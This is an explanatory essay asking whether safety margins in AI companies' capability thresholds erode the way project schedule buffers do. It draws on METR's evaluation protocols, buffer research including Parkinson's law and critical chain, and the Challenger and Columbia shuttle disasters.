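# Do safety margins in AI capability thresholds erode the way schedule buffers do?

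## What is the margin in a capability threshold?

A scaling policy, also called a frontier safety framework, is a company's published set of rules linking what its AI models can do to the precautions the company will take. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. Eleven more companies have since adopted similar documents, as the research organisation GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them.

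The idea came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposes that a developer name the abilities that its present protections could not contain, the protections it would need, and the tests that would give early warning. The developer would also commit to a response, up to pausing development, if dangerous abilities arrived before the protections did, and explain how outsiders could check that it kept its word.

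Nine of the twelve policies surveyed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) contain capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless stronger safeguards are in place. Companies usually describe this level in words. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, which the survey reproduces, when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021.

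A company could instead state its limit as an amount of training computation, or directly as a probability and size of harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) treats capability as a workable compromise. Computation is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger, and nobody can yet estimate the harm itself reliably. Capability is more closely related to danger than computation is, but it is still "an indirect proxy for risk".

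If a company responded only when a model reached the capability threshold, it would respond too late. It therefore picks a lower test result, the trigger, at which it must respond. The evaluation margin is the distance between the trigger and the threshold. It serves the same purpose as spare time in a project schedule, and project managers have long complained that spare time gets used up whether or not anything goes wrong. Whether evaluation margins erode in the same way depends first on what they have to cover.

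### What a dangerous capability evaluation measures

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model has abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping with biological weapons or breaking into computer networks. Some evaluations are sets of questions, some are practical tasks, and others are trials that compare people who use the model with people who don't.

An example protocol from METR (2024) shows how a test becomes a number. It concerns autonomy, meaning a model's ability to carry out substantial harmful tasks from start to finish without human help as the bottleneck. The tasks fall into levels according to how long they take a person: level 0 holds tasks of one to four minutes, and in general level L holds tasks of between 4^L and 4^(L+1) minutes. Evaluators run the model several times, average its success rate within each level, and add up the averages. They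 then convert that sum, S, into a time horizon:

H = 4^S / 60 hours

If a model completes every task at level 0, 94% at level 1, 80% at level 2, 50% at level 3 and 10% at level 4, its success rates sum to 3.34 and its horizon is about 1.7 hours. Because the scale is exponential, modest improvements lengthen the horizon a lot. Ten more percentage points of success at each of five levels add 0.5 to the sum and double the horizon.

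METR would have a developer adjust the raw score for further scaling and better testing before comparing it with a threshold. In 2024, METR thought the science was too young to defend a full table of scores and precautions. It offered one deliberately cautious figure, judging that with a measured horizon below one hour, even a further fourfold scale-up was unlikely to carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe.

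### Why the trigger sits below the threshold

Companies test at intervals, and models improve in between. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls the trigger an "alert threshold" and uses it to flag that a model may reach a "critical capability level", Google's term for a capability threshold, before the next full assessment. When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced the framework, it promised to run its early warning tests often enough to have notice before a model reached such a level. Notice is valuable because safeguards take time. The Frontier Model Forum says that for biological and cyber risks in particular, countermeasures may need significant resources and lead time before release.

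A very low trigger would give the most notice, but it could also go off for plainly harmless models. METR worried from the start about evaluations that "constantly sound false alarms". When that happens, a company spends money on precautions it does not need, and its staff learn to discount the alarm. So the size of the margin is a compromise, and there will nearly always be a respectable argument for making it smaller.

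### What the margin has to cover

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary code drafted by independent experts and published in July 2025, requires signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The requirement is in the code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces as *Safety & Security Chapter*. The margin has to allow for capability gains after the assessment, for weak testing, for the past accuracy of similar assessments, and for safeguards that fail.

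One thing the margin covers is growth in capability between tests. A company may train its model further, or build a larger one, before it tests again. Developers often express this growth in effective compute, a measure that converts better performance into the extra training computation that would have produced it. The margin has to exceed the growth between tests, so a fixed margin protects less when progress speeds up or the company tests less often.

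Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, through prompting, tools, computing time or further training. There is also an elicitation gap on the day of the test, which is the difference between what the test showed and what the same model can do when better elicited. Some causes of the gap are trivial. METR's (2024) elicitation guidelines list "spurious" failures, in which the software around the model cuts off the task instructions, the model refuses on ethical grounds but would comply after a little fine-tuning, or it submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget unused. METR wants evaluators to fix such failures or count the run as a success. "Real" failures, such as reasoning wrongly about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. METR says evaluators should try to overcome these on practice tasks and count any that remain as failures. It called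 these recommendations informed guesses that it had not yet tested by experiment.

Post-training enhancements are techniques, such as better tools, prompts or fine-tuning, that cheaply improve a finished model after it has been tested. Testers could have closed the elicitation gap during the test, but they can only forecast enhancements that are invented later. Models with openly downloadable weights are the hardest case, since anyone can modify them and the developer cannot take them back. For these models, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises staying well below the level of a human expert, perhaps halfway to it.

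The last item is measurement error. METR has seen large differences between repeated runs of the same agent on the same task, even with the model's randomness setting at zero. Suppose a company's safety argument requires 95% confidence that a model is below some threshold, and the 95% confidence interval includes the threshold. METR advises the company either to run all the tasks again, with a statistical correction for stopping once the answer is favourable, or to treat the model as above the threshold. Raman and colleagues also recommend a larger sample when there is an overlap. More runs don't reduce the elicitation gap, however, because they measure a badly elicited model's performance more precisely without showing what the model could do if elicited well.

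The far end of the margin, the ability at which a model becomes dangerous, is uncertain too, because nobody has measured it. The threshold's position is based on guesses about what an attack requires and how the world would respond. When Anthropic explained its rewritten policy in February 2026, it said its pre-set capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it anticipated. Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it.

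A threshold's position also depends on what the model is compared with. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds given that similar models already exist, rather than its absolute risk. OpenAI's 2021 baseline is fixed, but a threshold that compares a model with its current rivals moves up whenever a rival releases something stronger, even if the world has become no better at coping. Raman and colleagues call this a "slippery slope", and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) raises the same objection to many company frameworks, arguing that the comparison can gradually normalise risks that nobody would have accepted at the outset.

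### An invented example

Suppose experts estimate that danger begins at 80 on a 100-point test, and a company sets its trigger at 60, which leaves a margin of 20 points. The company's new model scores 55, so the company has no duty to respond, and the model appears to be 25 points from danger.

Suppose better elicitation on the same day would have given a score of 68. Over the following months, outside developers build tools that raise the same model's score to 76. The test has an error of 6 points either way.

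| What the number describes | Score | Distance from 80 |
|---|---|---|
| The test as the company ran it | 55 | 25 |
| The same model, better elicited | 68 | 12 |
| The same model with later tools | 76 | 4 |
| Upper end of the error range | 82 | −2 |

The model's true ability lies somewhere between 70 and 82, so the margin may be gone. Nobody moved the trigger, so the company's policy still shows a 20-point margin. The model should also have reached the trigger on the day of the test, when it would have scored 68 with good elicitation.

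The arithmetic generalises. Let T be the threshold and A the trigger. Let *e* be the elicitation gap, *p* the gain from post-training enhancements, *m* the measurement error and *g* the growth before the next test. A model that scores just under the trigger is sure to stay below the threshold until the next test only if

T − A > e + p + m + g

Here the first three terms come to 13 + 8 + 6 = 27, which exceeds the margin of 20 even before any growth is counted. A trigger that allowed for them would have been below 53, and the model's 55 would have tripped it. This is a worst-case sum, and a company could reasonably argue that all four terms are unlikely to turn out badly at once, and accept a somewhat smaller margin. But the sum also assumes that danger begins at 80. If it really begins at 75, the model with its later tools is over the line even with no measurement error.

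### Use, revision and erosion

A schedule buffer is extra time that a planner adds to a project to absorb delays nobody can foresee individually. A builder who expects forty days of work and promises to finish in fifty has a ten-day buffer against rain, illness and late deliveries.

If it rains for eight days, two days of buffer remain, and the buffer has served its purpose. An evaluation margin serves its purpose in the same way when the testers worked as hard as the plan assumed and somebody later found a tool that adds 8 points to the score. The company then has less room than before and ought to act on that.

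Revision on evidence is different because the company has learned that a smaller margin is enough. For example, if a longer test cuts the measurement error from 6 points to 2, and the old margin was adequate, the company can raise its trigger by 4 points and be as safe as before. Google allows this kind of revision. When a model reaches an alert threshold but Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, Google may update the alert threshold as part of its response. It may also adjust alert thresholds when fast progress makes the buffer inadequate.

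A margin erodes when it shrinks without new evidence that a smaller one is enough. This can happen openly, when a company raises its trigger or reinterprets its threshold because a model has come inconveniently close. It can also happen without a change to any document. For example, a team that had three weeks to elicit one model gets four days for the next, and the elicitation gap grows from 5 points to 13. A builder does the same by starting a week late because there are ten days to spare.

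Scores and triggers alone will not show whether a margin was used or eroded. The 13 points in the invented example count as use if the testers did what the margin's designers assumed, and as erosion if they did less because the trigger looked far away. To tell which, an observer needs a record, written before the test, of what the margin allowed for each of the four demands. The European code partly meets this need, since signatories report the details of their margins to the EU's AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold.

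The observer also needs a record of elicitation effort and some later check on what that effort missed. METR proposes two such checks: having another team try to improve the model's performance significantly, and comparing the ability evaluators projected with the ability the model later showed. Gaps that stay within the allowance across models suggest that the margin is being used rather than eroded. If the gaps outgrow the allowance while the hours spent on elicitation fall, that looks like erosion. Falling hours alone don't show erosion, because a company may sensibly spend less on a model that is far from danger.

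When a company moves a trigger or redefines a threshold, the order of events matters. The test is whether the same evidence would have justified the same change if the model had scored 30. The European code requires companies to keep a changelog of how and why they changed their frameworks, so there is a record of the date and the stated reason. Judging that reason requires looking at the evidence behind it. In 2024, METR expected that the right response to crossing a cautious early threshold would often be to pause and build better tests, and it warned that developers would then face intense pressure to build tests that "produce the desired result". It therefore wanted independent experts to examine the new tests.

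Developers who revise margins in response to evidence should sometimes widen them, so a long run of revisions that only loosen thresholds is a further sign of erosion. But METR advised developers to make their first thresholds very conservative. Where they followed that advice, better evidence would mostly shrink the margins, so a run of loosened thresholds is weaker evidence of erosion.

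## What uses up schedule buffers, and how good is the evidence?

Project managers usually explain the loss of a schedule buffer in one of four ways. People may work more slowly because they have time, or they may start later. They may work hard and finish early, but the time they save is lost because the next task still starts on its planned date. Or a manager may cut the buffer before the work begins. The evidence is much stronger for some of these explanations than for others, and they don't all call for the same remedy.

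### How spare time disappears

Parkinson's law states that work expands to fill the time available for its completion. The British historian C. Northcote Parkinson formulated it in 1955 and, as TIME reported, regarded it as satire. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018) retells his story of an elderly lady who spends a whole day sending her niece a postcard, which a busy person might do in five minutes. In a project, somebody who needs six days for a task and has ten may spend the other four on polishing and extra checks. The task then finishes exactly on schedule, and nobody learns that it could have finished on day six.

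Student syndrome takes its name from students who leave their homework until the night before. The work takes no longer, but it starts later. Suppose again that a task needs six days and the schedule allows ten. Someone who starts at once and then loses three days to illness still finishes on day nine. Someone who waits four days before starting, and then loses three days to illness, finishes on day thirteen, because the wait had already used up the buffer.

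A schedule can also lose time when nobody wastes any. Suppose two consecutive tasks are each planned at ten days. The first team finishes in eight, but the second team has other work until day ten, or nobody tells it that the job is ready. It starts on day ten and takes twelve days, so the project finishes two days late even though the work took the planned twenty days. The losses add up over a longer chain. If each of nine tasks is equally likely to finish two days early or two days late, and no team ever starts before its scheduled date, the chain finishes nearly four days late on average. Parallel work makes this worse. If a step needs three inputs, and each has an even chance of arriving on time, all three will arrive on time only once in eight.

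The remaining explanation is that managers cut estimates because they suspect their staff of padding them. Suppose a task needs ten days and a prudent engineer asks for fourteen. Her manager cuts a fifth, which leaves 11.2 days and very little buffer. After this has happened a few times, she asks for 17.5 days, and the same cut brings her back to fourteen. The manager's suspicion is now correct, and an honest newcomer who asks for fourteen days will lose most of a buffer that he needs. Nobody has learned anything about the risks of the work, so this is erosion rather than revision based on evidence.

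The planning fallacy is the tendency to predict that a task will take less time than it does, even when similar tasks have overrun before. It makes a buffer too small from the start, whereas the other mechanisms use up a buffer that could have been big enough. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a study in which people gave minimum and maximum times for software tasks and were supposed to be 98% sure that the actual time would fall in between, but it did so in only 57% of cases. A buffer that stretched to such a maximum would often run out even if everyone worked as fast as they could.

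Underestimating the work can look just like Parkinson's law from the outside, because in both cases the buffer is gone by the end. But a manager should make the buffer bigger if the planners underestimated the work, and shrink it or hold it back if people are wasting it.

### Experiments with too much time

Elliot Aronson, a social psychologist at the University of Texas, became interested in Parkinson's law after spending three summer weeks on a lecture he could have written in three hours. He gave one group of student volunteers five minutes to prepare a talk about smoking and another group fifteen. Both groups then did a similar task at their own pace. According to TIME, the first group again took about five minutes, while the second averaged eight.

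The second group took 60% longer on a task for which both groups had the same freedom, so the earlier spare time still affected how long they took after it was gone. This is a little worrying for schedules, because it suggests that a padded duration can become the normal one, to which the next planner adds more padding. It is less clear that the extra three minutes were wasted, since some of the slower students may have prepared better talks.

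Brannon, Hershberger and Brock (1999), in *Timeless Demonstrations of Parkinson's First Law*, argued that no one had yet demonstrated the law in individuals without artefacts. They told undergraduates to expect four sets of photographs of faces to judge by a subjective criterion. Before the third set, they told some of the students that the fourth was cancelled. With time to spare, these students took longer over the third set than the controls did.

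Brannon and colleagues found the same effect in two exact replications. In a fourth study, students processed negatively toned phrases against an objective criterion, and again they slowed down when they had time left over. This is the best direct evidence for Parkinson's law among the experiments here, because only the available time changed. But the students were doing short tasks with little reason to hurry, unlike a building contractor who pays a penalty for every late day or an engineer who knows that the spare time is there for emergencies.

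Evidence from software companies is closer to ordinary project work. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report a study of development teams whose clients had negotiated their time estimates down. Teams whose estimates were cut by up to 20% were more productive than teams that kept their original estimates, but productivity tended to fall again with larger cuts. The gain from smaller cuts fits Parkinson's law, because it suggests that the original estimates contained slack and that the teams used it. But clients may have pressed hardest where they could see that an estimate was generous.

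Removing slack can be a mistake because it can lower the quality of the work. In an experiment by Jørgensen and a colleague, programmers made more errors when the experimenters set the predicted time 40% below what the programmers' previous work implied. *Time Pressure, Performance, and Productivity* (2012), a review of research on groups and teams, also found that time pressure generally impairs performance because it limits people's capacity for thought. So if a manager removes a buffer and the project finishes sooner, she still needs to check the quality of the work before concluding that the buffer was waste.

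Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen also describe a company that paid project leaders a bonus for accurate time predictions. The next year, accuracy improved greatly but productivity fell. The project leaders had raised their predictions until they were almost certain not to exceed them, then spent the extra time on quality, training, testing and documentation. The company soon dropped the bonus. A single anecdote proves little, but this one makes idleness seem a less likely explanation for Parkinson's law. People can nearly always find something useful to do with spare time, and they may not be the ones who need the buffer later.

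### What happens on real projects

Student syndrome has weaker support than Parkinson's law. North Carolina State University's *Study IDs Trouble Areas, Aims to Speed Up Construction Projects* describes its researchers' survey of 180 construction professionals across the United States. Min Liu, the senior author, says that if a foreman expects a task to take three days but allots four, it will more likely take four. But the survey covered why people add time buffers and how large they make them, not when they started work, so it doesn't show how often buffers lead to late starts.

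The survey does show that builders add buffers with real hazards in mind. The researchers sorted 47 reasons into nine categories, including weather, materials, equipment and the quality of drawings and plans. Protecting the company's reputation was a frequent reason but added little time. Waiting for a permit was a rare reason but could add a lot, and project complexity was both frequent and important. A manager who treats all of this as padding will cut buffers that the site needs. NC State suggests that managers review the reasons likely to produce the longest buffers, then decide which buffers are necessary.

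Researchers have studied what happens to buffers after work begins by comparing planned and actual task durations. If people hide early finishes or slow down to fill the time, the records should contain too few early tasks and too many that end exactly on schedule. Trietsch, Mazmanyan and colleagues turned this idea into a statistical model in *Modeling activity times by the Parkinson distribution with a lognormal core* (2012). They assume that the ratio of actual to planned duration follows a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve on which long overruns are more common than equally large savings, and that people then report some of the early tasks as on time. The model fitted field data from several sources.

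Colin and Vanhoucke (2015), in *Empirical Perspective on Activity Durations for Project-Management Simulation Studies*, applied the model to 24 projects, most of them in construction. One was a commercial building worth about €1.5 million. Of its 71 tasks, 35 finished exactly on time, 22 finished late and only 14 finished early. The planners had allowed 291 working days, but the project took 360. Parkinson's law alone can't explain the overrun, because work that merely fills the available time does not run over. But if it eliminated many early finishes, the project had little saved time to offset the late ones, so even a schedule with plenty of padding could overrun.

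Thirteen of the 24 projects fitted the model, and the other eleven did not fit at any stage of the test. One of the thirteen fitted without any allowance for hidden early finishes, so allowing for the Parkinson effect improved the fit for at most twelve. Even a good fit does not identify the cause. Citing work by Gutierrez and Kouvelis from 1991, Colin and Vanhoucke note that workers may use up their time by starting late, by moving people to other jobs, or by reporting an early task as on time. If the next team began early anyway, a false report distorted the records but did not delay the project.

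A later study of a larger version of the same Belgian database shows how hard these records are to interpret. *A Statistical Method for Estimating Activity Uncertainty Parameters to Improve Project Forecasting* (2019) began with 125 projects and dropped 28 that lacked authentic time tracking. In 14 of the remaining 97, every task was recorded as ending exactly on time. The study treats those projects as cases of the Parkinson effect. But somebody could equally have copied the plan into the log, since it's hard to believe that no task on a whole building site finished even a day early or late. The study also cautions that some tasks recorded as on time really were, and its new method no longer discards all of them.

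Some projects do not use up their planned time. In three office-finishing projects that Colin and Vanhoucke analysed, the typical task that didn't finish exactly on time took about 41%, 51% and 73% of its planned duration respectively. The estimates must have been very generous, yet the work did not expand to fill them. Some projects in the larger database also finished ahead of schedule. So Parkinson's law is a tendency, and a manager can't assume that a buffer will be used up just because it exists.

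### Goldratt's critical chain

Eli Goldratt, a management writer, built a scheduling method around these complaints in his 1997 business novel *Critical Chain*. Herroelen and Leus (2000) explain the method in *On the merits and pitfalls of critical chain scheduling*. Planners commonly choose task durations that they have an 80% to 90% chance of meeting. Goldratt asks them to cut each estimate to one they have an even chance of meeting, which removes most of the padding. They then find the critical chain, the sequence of tasks that determines how long the project takes. The sequence depends on which tasks must come before others and which tasks need the same people.

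The planners put part of the time they removed into a single project buffer at the end of the chain, and they place smaller feeding buffers where other sequences of tasks join the chain. Individual tasks have no due dates. When one team finishes, the next starts as soon as it can, and people get a warning shortly before critical work reaches them. Each rule addresses one of the complaints. Tight targets leave no spare time for work to expand into or for people to use up by starting late, and quick handovers keep the time gained when a task finishes early. Because the buffer is visible, engineers have less reason to hide private buffers from their managers.

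Pooling has a statistical justification as well. Take nine tasks in a row with four days of padding each, or 36 days altogether. If delays on different tasks are independent, it is very unlikely that all nine will go badly at once, and some early finishes will offset some late ones. The variances of independent delays add up, and the variance is the square of the typical spread. If each task's padding is proportional to its spread, the pooled buffer is therefore

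B = √(9 × 4²) = √144 = 12 days

These twelve days protect the final date about as well as four days protect a single task. Thirty-six days would give more protection if nobody wasted any of them, so the argument for pooling depends on how much people waste. Suppose four days are enough for each task nine times out of ten, but Parkinson's law holds completely, so no task ever finishes early. Nothing can then make up for an overrun, and the project finishes on time only if all nine tasks stay within their allowance. The chance of that is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. With the pooled buffer and quick handovers, the chance of finishing on time is roughly 90% if the total delay is normally distributed, even though the schedule is 24 days shorter.

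A manager can also use the buffer to track how the project is going. *Critical chain buffer sizing* (Tenera, 2008) describes how late tasks use up buffer days and early ones restore them. The manager compares the days used with the work done. If three of the nine tasks are complete and the project has used two of its twelve buffer days, all is well. If it has used nine days by then, she should act, although nine would be no cause for alarm after eight tasks. Goldratt's method has two warning levels. At the first, the manager prepares a plan for catching up, and at the second she carries it out. She can't tell from the count alone whether the days went on bad weather or on a late start, so she also has to record the reasons if she wants to know whether the buffer is eroding.

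### Where critical chain runs into trouble

The calculation of twelve days assumes that delays are independent, and they often aren't. Several tasks may wait for the same supplier or the same overworked specialist, or they may all come from the same optimistic planner. Trietsch and colleagues found that task durations are "usually correlated and often uncalibrated". If every pair of the nine tasks has correlation ρ, the required buffer becomes

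B = 12 × √(1 + 8ρ)

| Correlation between delays | Pooled buffer needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 days |
| 0.1 | 16 days |
| 0.3 | 22 days |
| 0.5 | 27 days |
| 1 | 36 days |

Even a modest correlation between tasks removes much of the saving from pooling. At a correlation of 1, all the tasks go wrong together and pooling saves nothing.

Goldratt recommended the simpler rule of making the project buffer half as long as the trimmed chain. Herroelen and Leus object that this buffer grows in direct proportion to the chain, so a two-year project could end up with a year of buffer. The buffer grows more slowly under the square-root rule. If each of the nine tasks has four days of work and four days of padding, Goldratt's rule gives a buffer of 18 days and the square-root rule gives 12. For 36 such tasks, the buffers are 72 and 24 days. A company that uses the larger buffer can lose contracts because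 its promised dates look uncompetitive.

Herroelen and Leus also criticise the use of estimates that have an even chance of being met. Task durations are skewed, and the medians of skewed durations don't add up to the median of the total. If a task takes 4 days nine times out of ten and 24 days otherwise, its median is 4 days but its average is 6. For nine such tasks, the medians add up to 36 days, but the project will take 54 on average, and a twelve-day buffer would not cover the 18-day difference. They therefore recommend starting from average durations.

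Herroelen and Leus simulated 110 standard test projects of seven to fifty tasks under 32 combinations of scheduling rules. Goldratt's half-length rule could seriously overestimate the buffer needed, and the square-root rule did better, particularly on larger projects. Regularly updating the critical chain during a project also gave better forecasts and shorter projects. Advocates of critical chain advise against frequent rescheduling because it distracts the team, but delays can make a different sequence of tasks the critical one, leaving the buffer in the wrong place.

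These results are good evidence about buffer sizes and scheduling rules, but they don't test Goldratt's claims about human behaviour. The simulation drew each task's duration at random around its planned value, so spare time never slowed a task down. It therefore can't show whether people work faster when a manager removes their deadlines. Tenera's comparison of three sizing methods, on projects of 30 to 120 tasks, has the same limitation. It does show that pooling doesn't guarantee a short schedule, since the buffers lengthened the plans by 10% to 80%.

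Tukel and Rom (2006), in *Analysis of resource buffer management in critical chain scheduling*, simulated what happens when managers respond to delays. Under one of their four methods, the manager checks each task at its halfway point and, if it is behind, adds people or effort to cut its remaining duration by 20%. All four methods brought projects closer to their planned finish, partly because the simulation assumes that extra effort always works. The result therefore applies to managers who have spare people to assign, since those without can do little when they see the buffer running out.

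The case for critical chain as a whole rests largely on practitioners' reports. Tukel and Rom note that the literature contains many successful implementations. These deserve some weight, but companies have more reason to publish a success than a failure. A company that adopts the method also sets priorities among its projects, stops moving people back and forth between tasks, and gives the schedule more of its managers' attention. Any of these changes could speed up the work without a pooled buffer. Herroelen and Leus call the method an "important eye-opener" and think that protecting a schedule with buffers is sound, but they find the method's account of scheduling much too simple.

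The pooled buffer may also be vulnerable to the behaviour it is meant to prevent. Critical chain requires two schedules, one with the buffers and one that tells people to start as early as possible, and Herroelen and Leus point out that this is hard to explain to workers. Once workers know that a buffer protects their tasks, they may relax. They will also miss an even-chance estimate about half the time, and if their manager treats each miss as a failure, they will soon ask for safer estimates again.

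## Have safety margins in other industries worn away under pressure?

Engineering safety margins are a closer comparison for AI than schedule buffers, because a model that passes its capability threshold could contribute to deaths, while a late building costs money. People may guard a margin against disaster more carefully than spare days in a schedule. Some engineering margins still wore away over years under capable engineers. Others have held for half a century, and regulators deliberately reduced at least one because engineers had learned to measure better.

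### Why work drifts towards the edge

The Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) models this drift in *Risk management in a dynamic society*. In his model, work has three boundaries: the cost at which the company fails, the most effort staff will bear, and the point at which the work becomes unsafe. Managers press for efficiency and staff look for easier ways to do the job, which both push the work towards the safety boundary. People also vary how they work from day to day and tend to keep the variations that save money or effort. The work can therefore become more dangerous without anyone deciding to take a bigger risk.

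Nobody sees the safety boundary clearly, partly because hazardous plants have several layers of protection. If a worker skips one check, the other layers still prevent an accident, so nothing visibly goes wrong. How much the skipped check matters depends on what people in other departments have skipped. Before a ferry capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987, for example, added equipment, overloaded lorries and too many passengers made the ship less stable, while time pressure and the design of the berths changed how the crew docked. Different people made these decisions to save money or time, and none of them could see the combined effect.

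Rasmussen doubts that a wider margin helps for long, because people adapt to it. He gives ships' radar and anti-lock car brakes as examples. He would rather show people where the boundary is and let them practise near it. He argues that working close to a known boundary may be safer than demanding a large margin that wears away unpredictably under pressure.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a related change in judgement, which she called the "normalization of deviance". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) uses her term for the acceptance of events that are not supposed to happen. Engineers at first worry about damage that the design rules out, but the vehicle returns safely, so they let it fly again. When the damage recurs, they compare it with the earlier damage instead of with the design, and it looks ordinary. After enough repetitions, anyone who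 wants to stop a flight has to explain why this time is different. Unlike Rasmussen's workers, who can't see the edge they are approaching, these engineers have seen a warning and come to find it reassuring.

### Challenger's "safety factor of three"

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its solid-fuel rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed these joints. On earlier flights, gas had burned into some of the rings and sometimes blown past them. The design did not allow for this, but NASA kept flying the shuttle.

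Before Challenger's last launch, officials discussed an earlier flight on which gas had burned an O-ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so the officials concluded that there was "a safety factor of three". In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman objected that this misused the term, because the O-rings were not supposed to burn at all. He compared them to a bridge designed to bear three times its expected load in order to allow for surprise loads and flawed materials. If the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing.

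NASA also had little reason to think that the next ring would burn no deeper. Its engineers had fitted a curve in which the depth of damage rose with the 0.58 power of the heat, but some data points lay at twice the curve's value and others at half. That scatter alone meant that a ring predicted to burn to one-third of its radius could burn to two-thirds, which would cut the supposed safety factor from three to 1.5. The strength of the gas jet was unpredictable too, because it depended on holes in the putty around the joint. Depth was also not the only thing that mattered, since gas had blown past rings that it had not burned through.

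Feynman wanted to know whether NASA had treated only the rockets this way, so he examined the shuttle's main engines, which had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. NASA seems to have started with a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule, under which an engine could be certified for a given running time only if two sample engines had each run for twice that time without failing. Because mechanics kept replacing parts, NASA began to apply the rule to parts instead of whole engines. Then cracks appeared in the turbine blades of a fuel pump, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. The FAA counts a crack as a failure, so its rule would have given a limit of about 690 seconds, half that time, but NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds.

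NASA defended the figure of 1,375 seconds as cautious because one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracking, and half of that was 1,900. But two other turbines that ran at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them, and later experiments produced cracks at 1,150 seconds. NASA finally argued that only a completely broken blade counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed.

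Feynman accepted that cracks might grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them in time. Three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with cracked blades, and no blade had broken. But these few runs did not show that a blade could never break during a flight, and NASA had a practical reason to keep the limit high, because one of Challenger's engines was due to be very close to it by the end of its flight. Every change had a technical argument behind it and made flying easier. Feynman blamed the launch schedule. Engineers could not work fast enough to meet the originally conservative criteria, so "the criteria are altered so that flights may still be certified in time".

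### Columbia and the space station's deadline

The space shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth in February 2003, and its seven astronauts died. A piece of insulating foam from the external fuel tank had hit its left wing during launch. The original design requirements did not allow the tank to shed such debris, but debris had damaged the shuttle since its first flight in 1981. Technicians replaced more than 300 heat-shield tiles after that flight.

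In 1983 a large piece of foam came off a fitting called the left bipod ramp. NASA classed this as an in-flight anomaly, meaning somebody had to solve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Managers closed the case once technicians had repaired the tiles, although nobody had fixed the foam loss. After another loss in 1992, one NASA office called the damage an "accepted flight risk" and another decided it was not a safety issue.

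NASA had already had a narrow escape in 1988, when debris from a booster rocket knocked a tile off the shuttle Atlantis and exposed the skin underneath to the heat of re-entry. The tile happened to cover a thick aluminium plate. The shuttle's commander later told the Board that without the plate, the heat might have burned through.

Foam came off the left bipod ramp again in October 2002. This time managers rejected a recommendation to class the loss as an anomaly. They asked for an explanation by 5 December, after the next shuttle flight, which was due on 10 November. They then let the deadline slip until after Columbia's flight too. According to a slide at the next flight's safety review, foam had not yet done dangerous damage in 112 flights. NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99% chance that no foam would come off the same area. The Board examined the 72 flights with good enough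 pictures, including Columbia's last, and found seven such losses, about one in ten.

NASA was then trying to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004. The station was late and over budget, and the agency needed to regain the trust of the White House and Congress. The date was realistic when managers approved it in 2001, and they assumed they could move it if necessary. By late summer 2002, delays had reduced the spare time in the schedule, and NASA had to fly ten missions in less than sixteen months to meet the date.

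In monthly briefings for the head of NASA, more than half the slides typically dealt with the schedule margin for Node 2. Managers planned work over holidays, arranged for a third shift, and skipped or postponed some tests they had previously called requirements. They gave up some safety margin to gain schedule margin, but by December the schedule margin was gone and they expected to launch a month or two late. Foam received much less attention. NASA had not properly analysed the trend in foam losses and had failed to notice two of the earlier ones.

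The deadline could only have affected the last steps towards the accident, especially the decision to keep flying after October 2002, because NASA had tolerated foam damage for twenty years before anyone chose the date. The Board found that the date appeared to have influenced managers and may have subtly affected how they handled the strike on Columbia. Senior managers denied that there was undue pressure, but the workforce said there was, and the Board thought the evidence supported the workforce's account. Managers had another reason to hurry, because delaying the next flight would have kept the station's crew in orbit beyond an agreed limit of 180 days.

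### Margins that held, and one that shrank for good reason

American law requires aircraft structures to have a factor of safety of 1.5, which means they must withstand one and a half times the limit load, the greatest load expected in service. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Factor of safety* (2010) contains this rule, and its current wording dates from 1970. Manufacturers have had a reason to want a lower factor throughout that time, because it would allow lighter aircraft, which burn less fuel.

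A fixed multiplier would offer little protection if a manufacturer could underestimate the load, so another rule requires manufacturers to check their calculations by measuring loads in flight, unless they can show that their method is reliable. The 1.5 rule applies only "unless otherwise specified", and the FAA makes exceptions. For the Boeing 737-900ER, the FAA's *Airworthiness standards* set the strength required after a system failure according to how likely that failure is. The FAA published this exception and discussed comments on it, so anyone can see what changed and why.

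The US Navy created its SUBSAFE programme after losing a submarine in 1963. The programme certifies that a submarine's hull will keep water out and that its critical systems can recover from flooding. NASA (2002) is an interim report on a study of the programme, dated 20 December, less than a month before Columbia's last launch. It notes that the Navy granted few waivers and had a separate organisation to check compliance.

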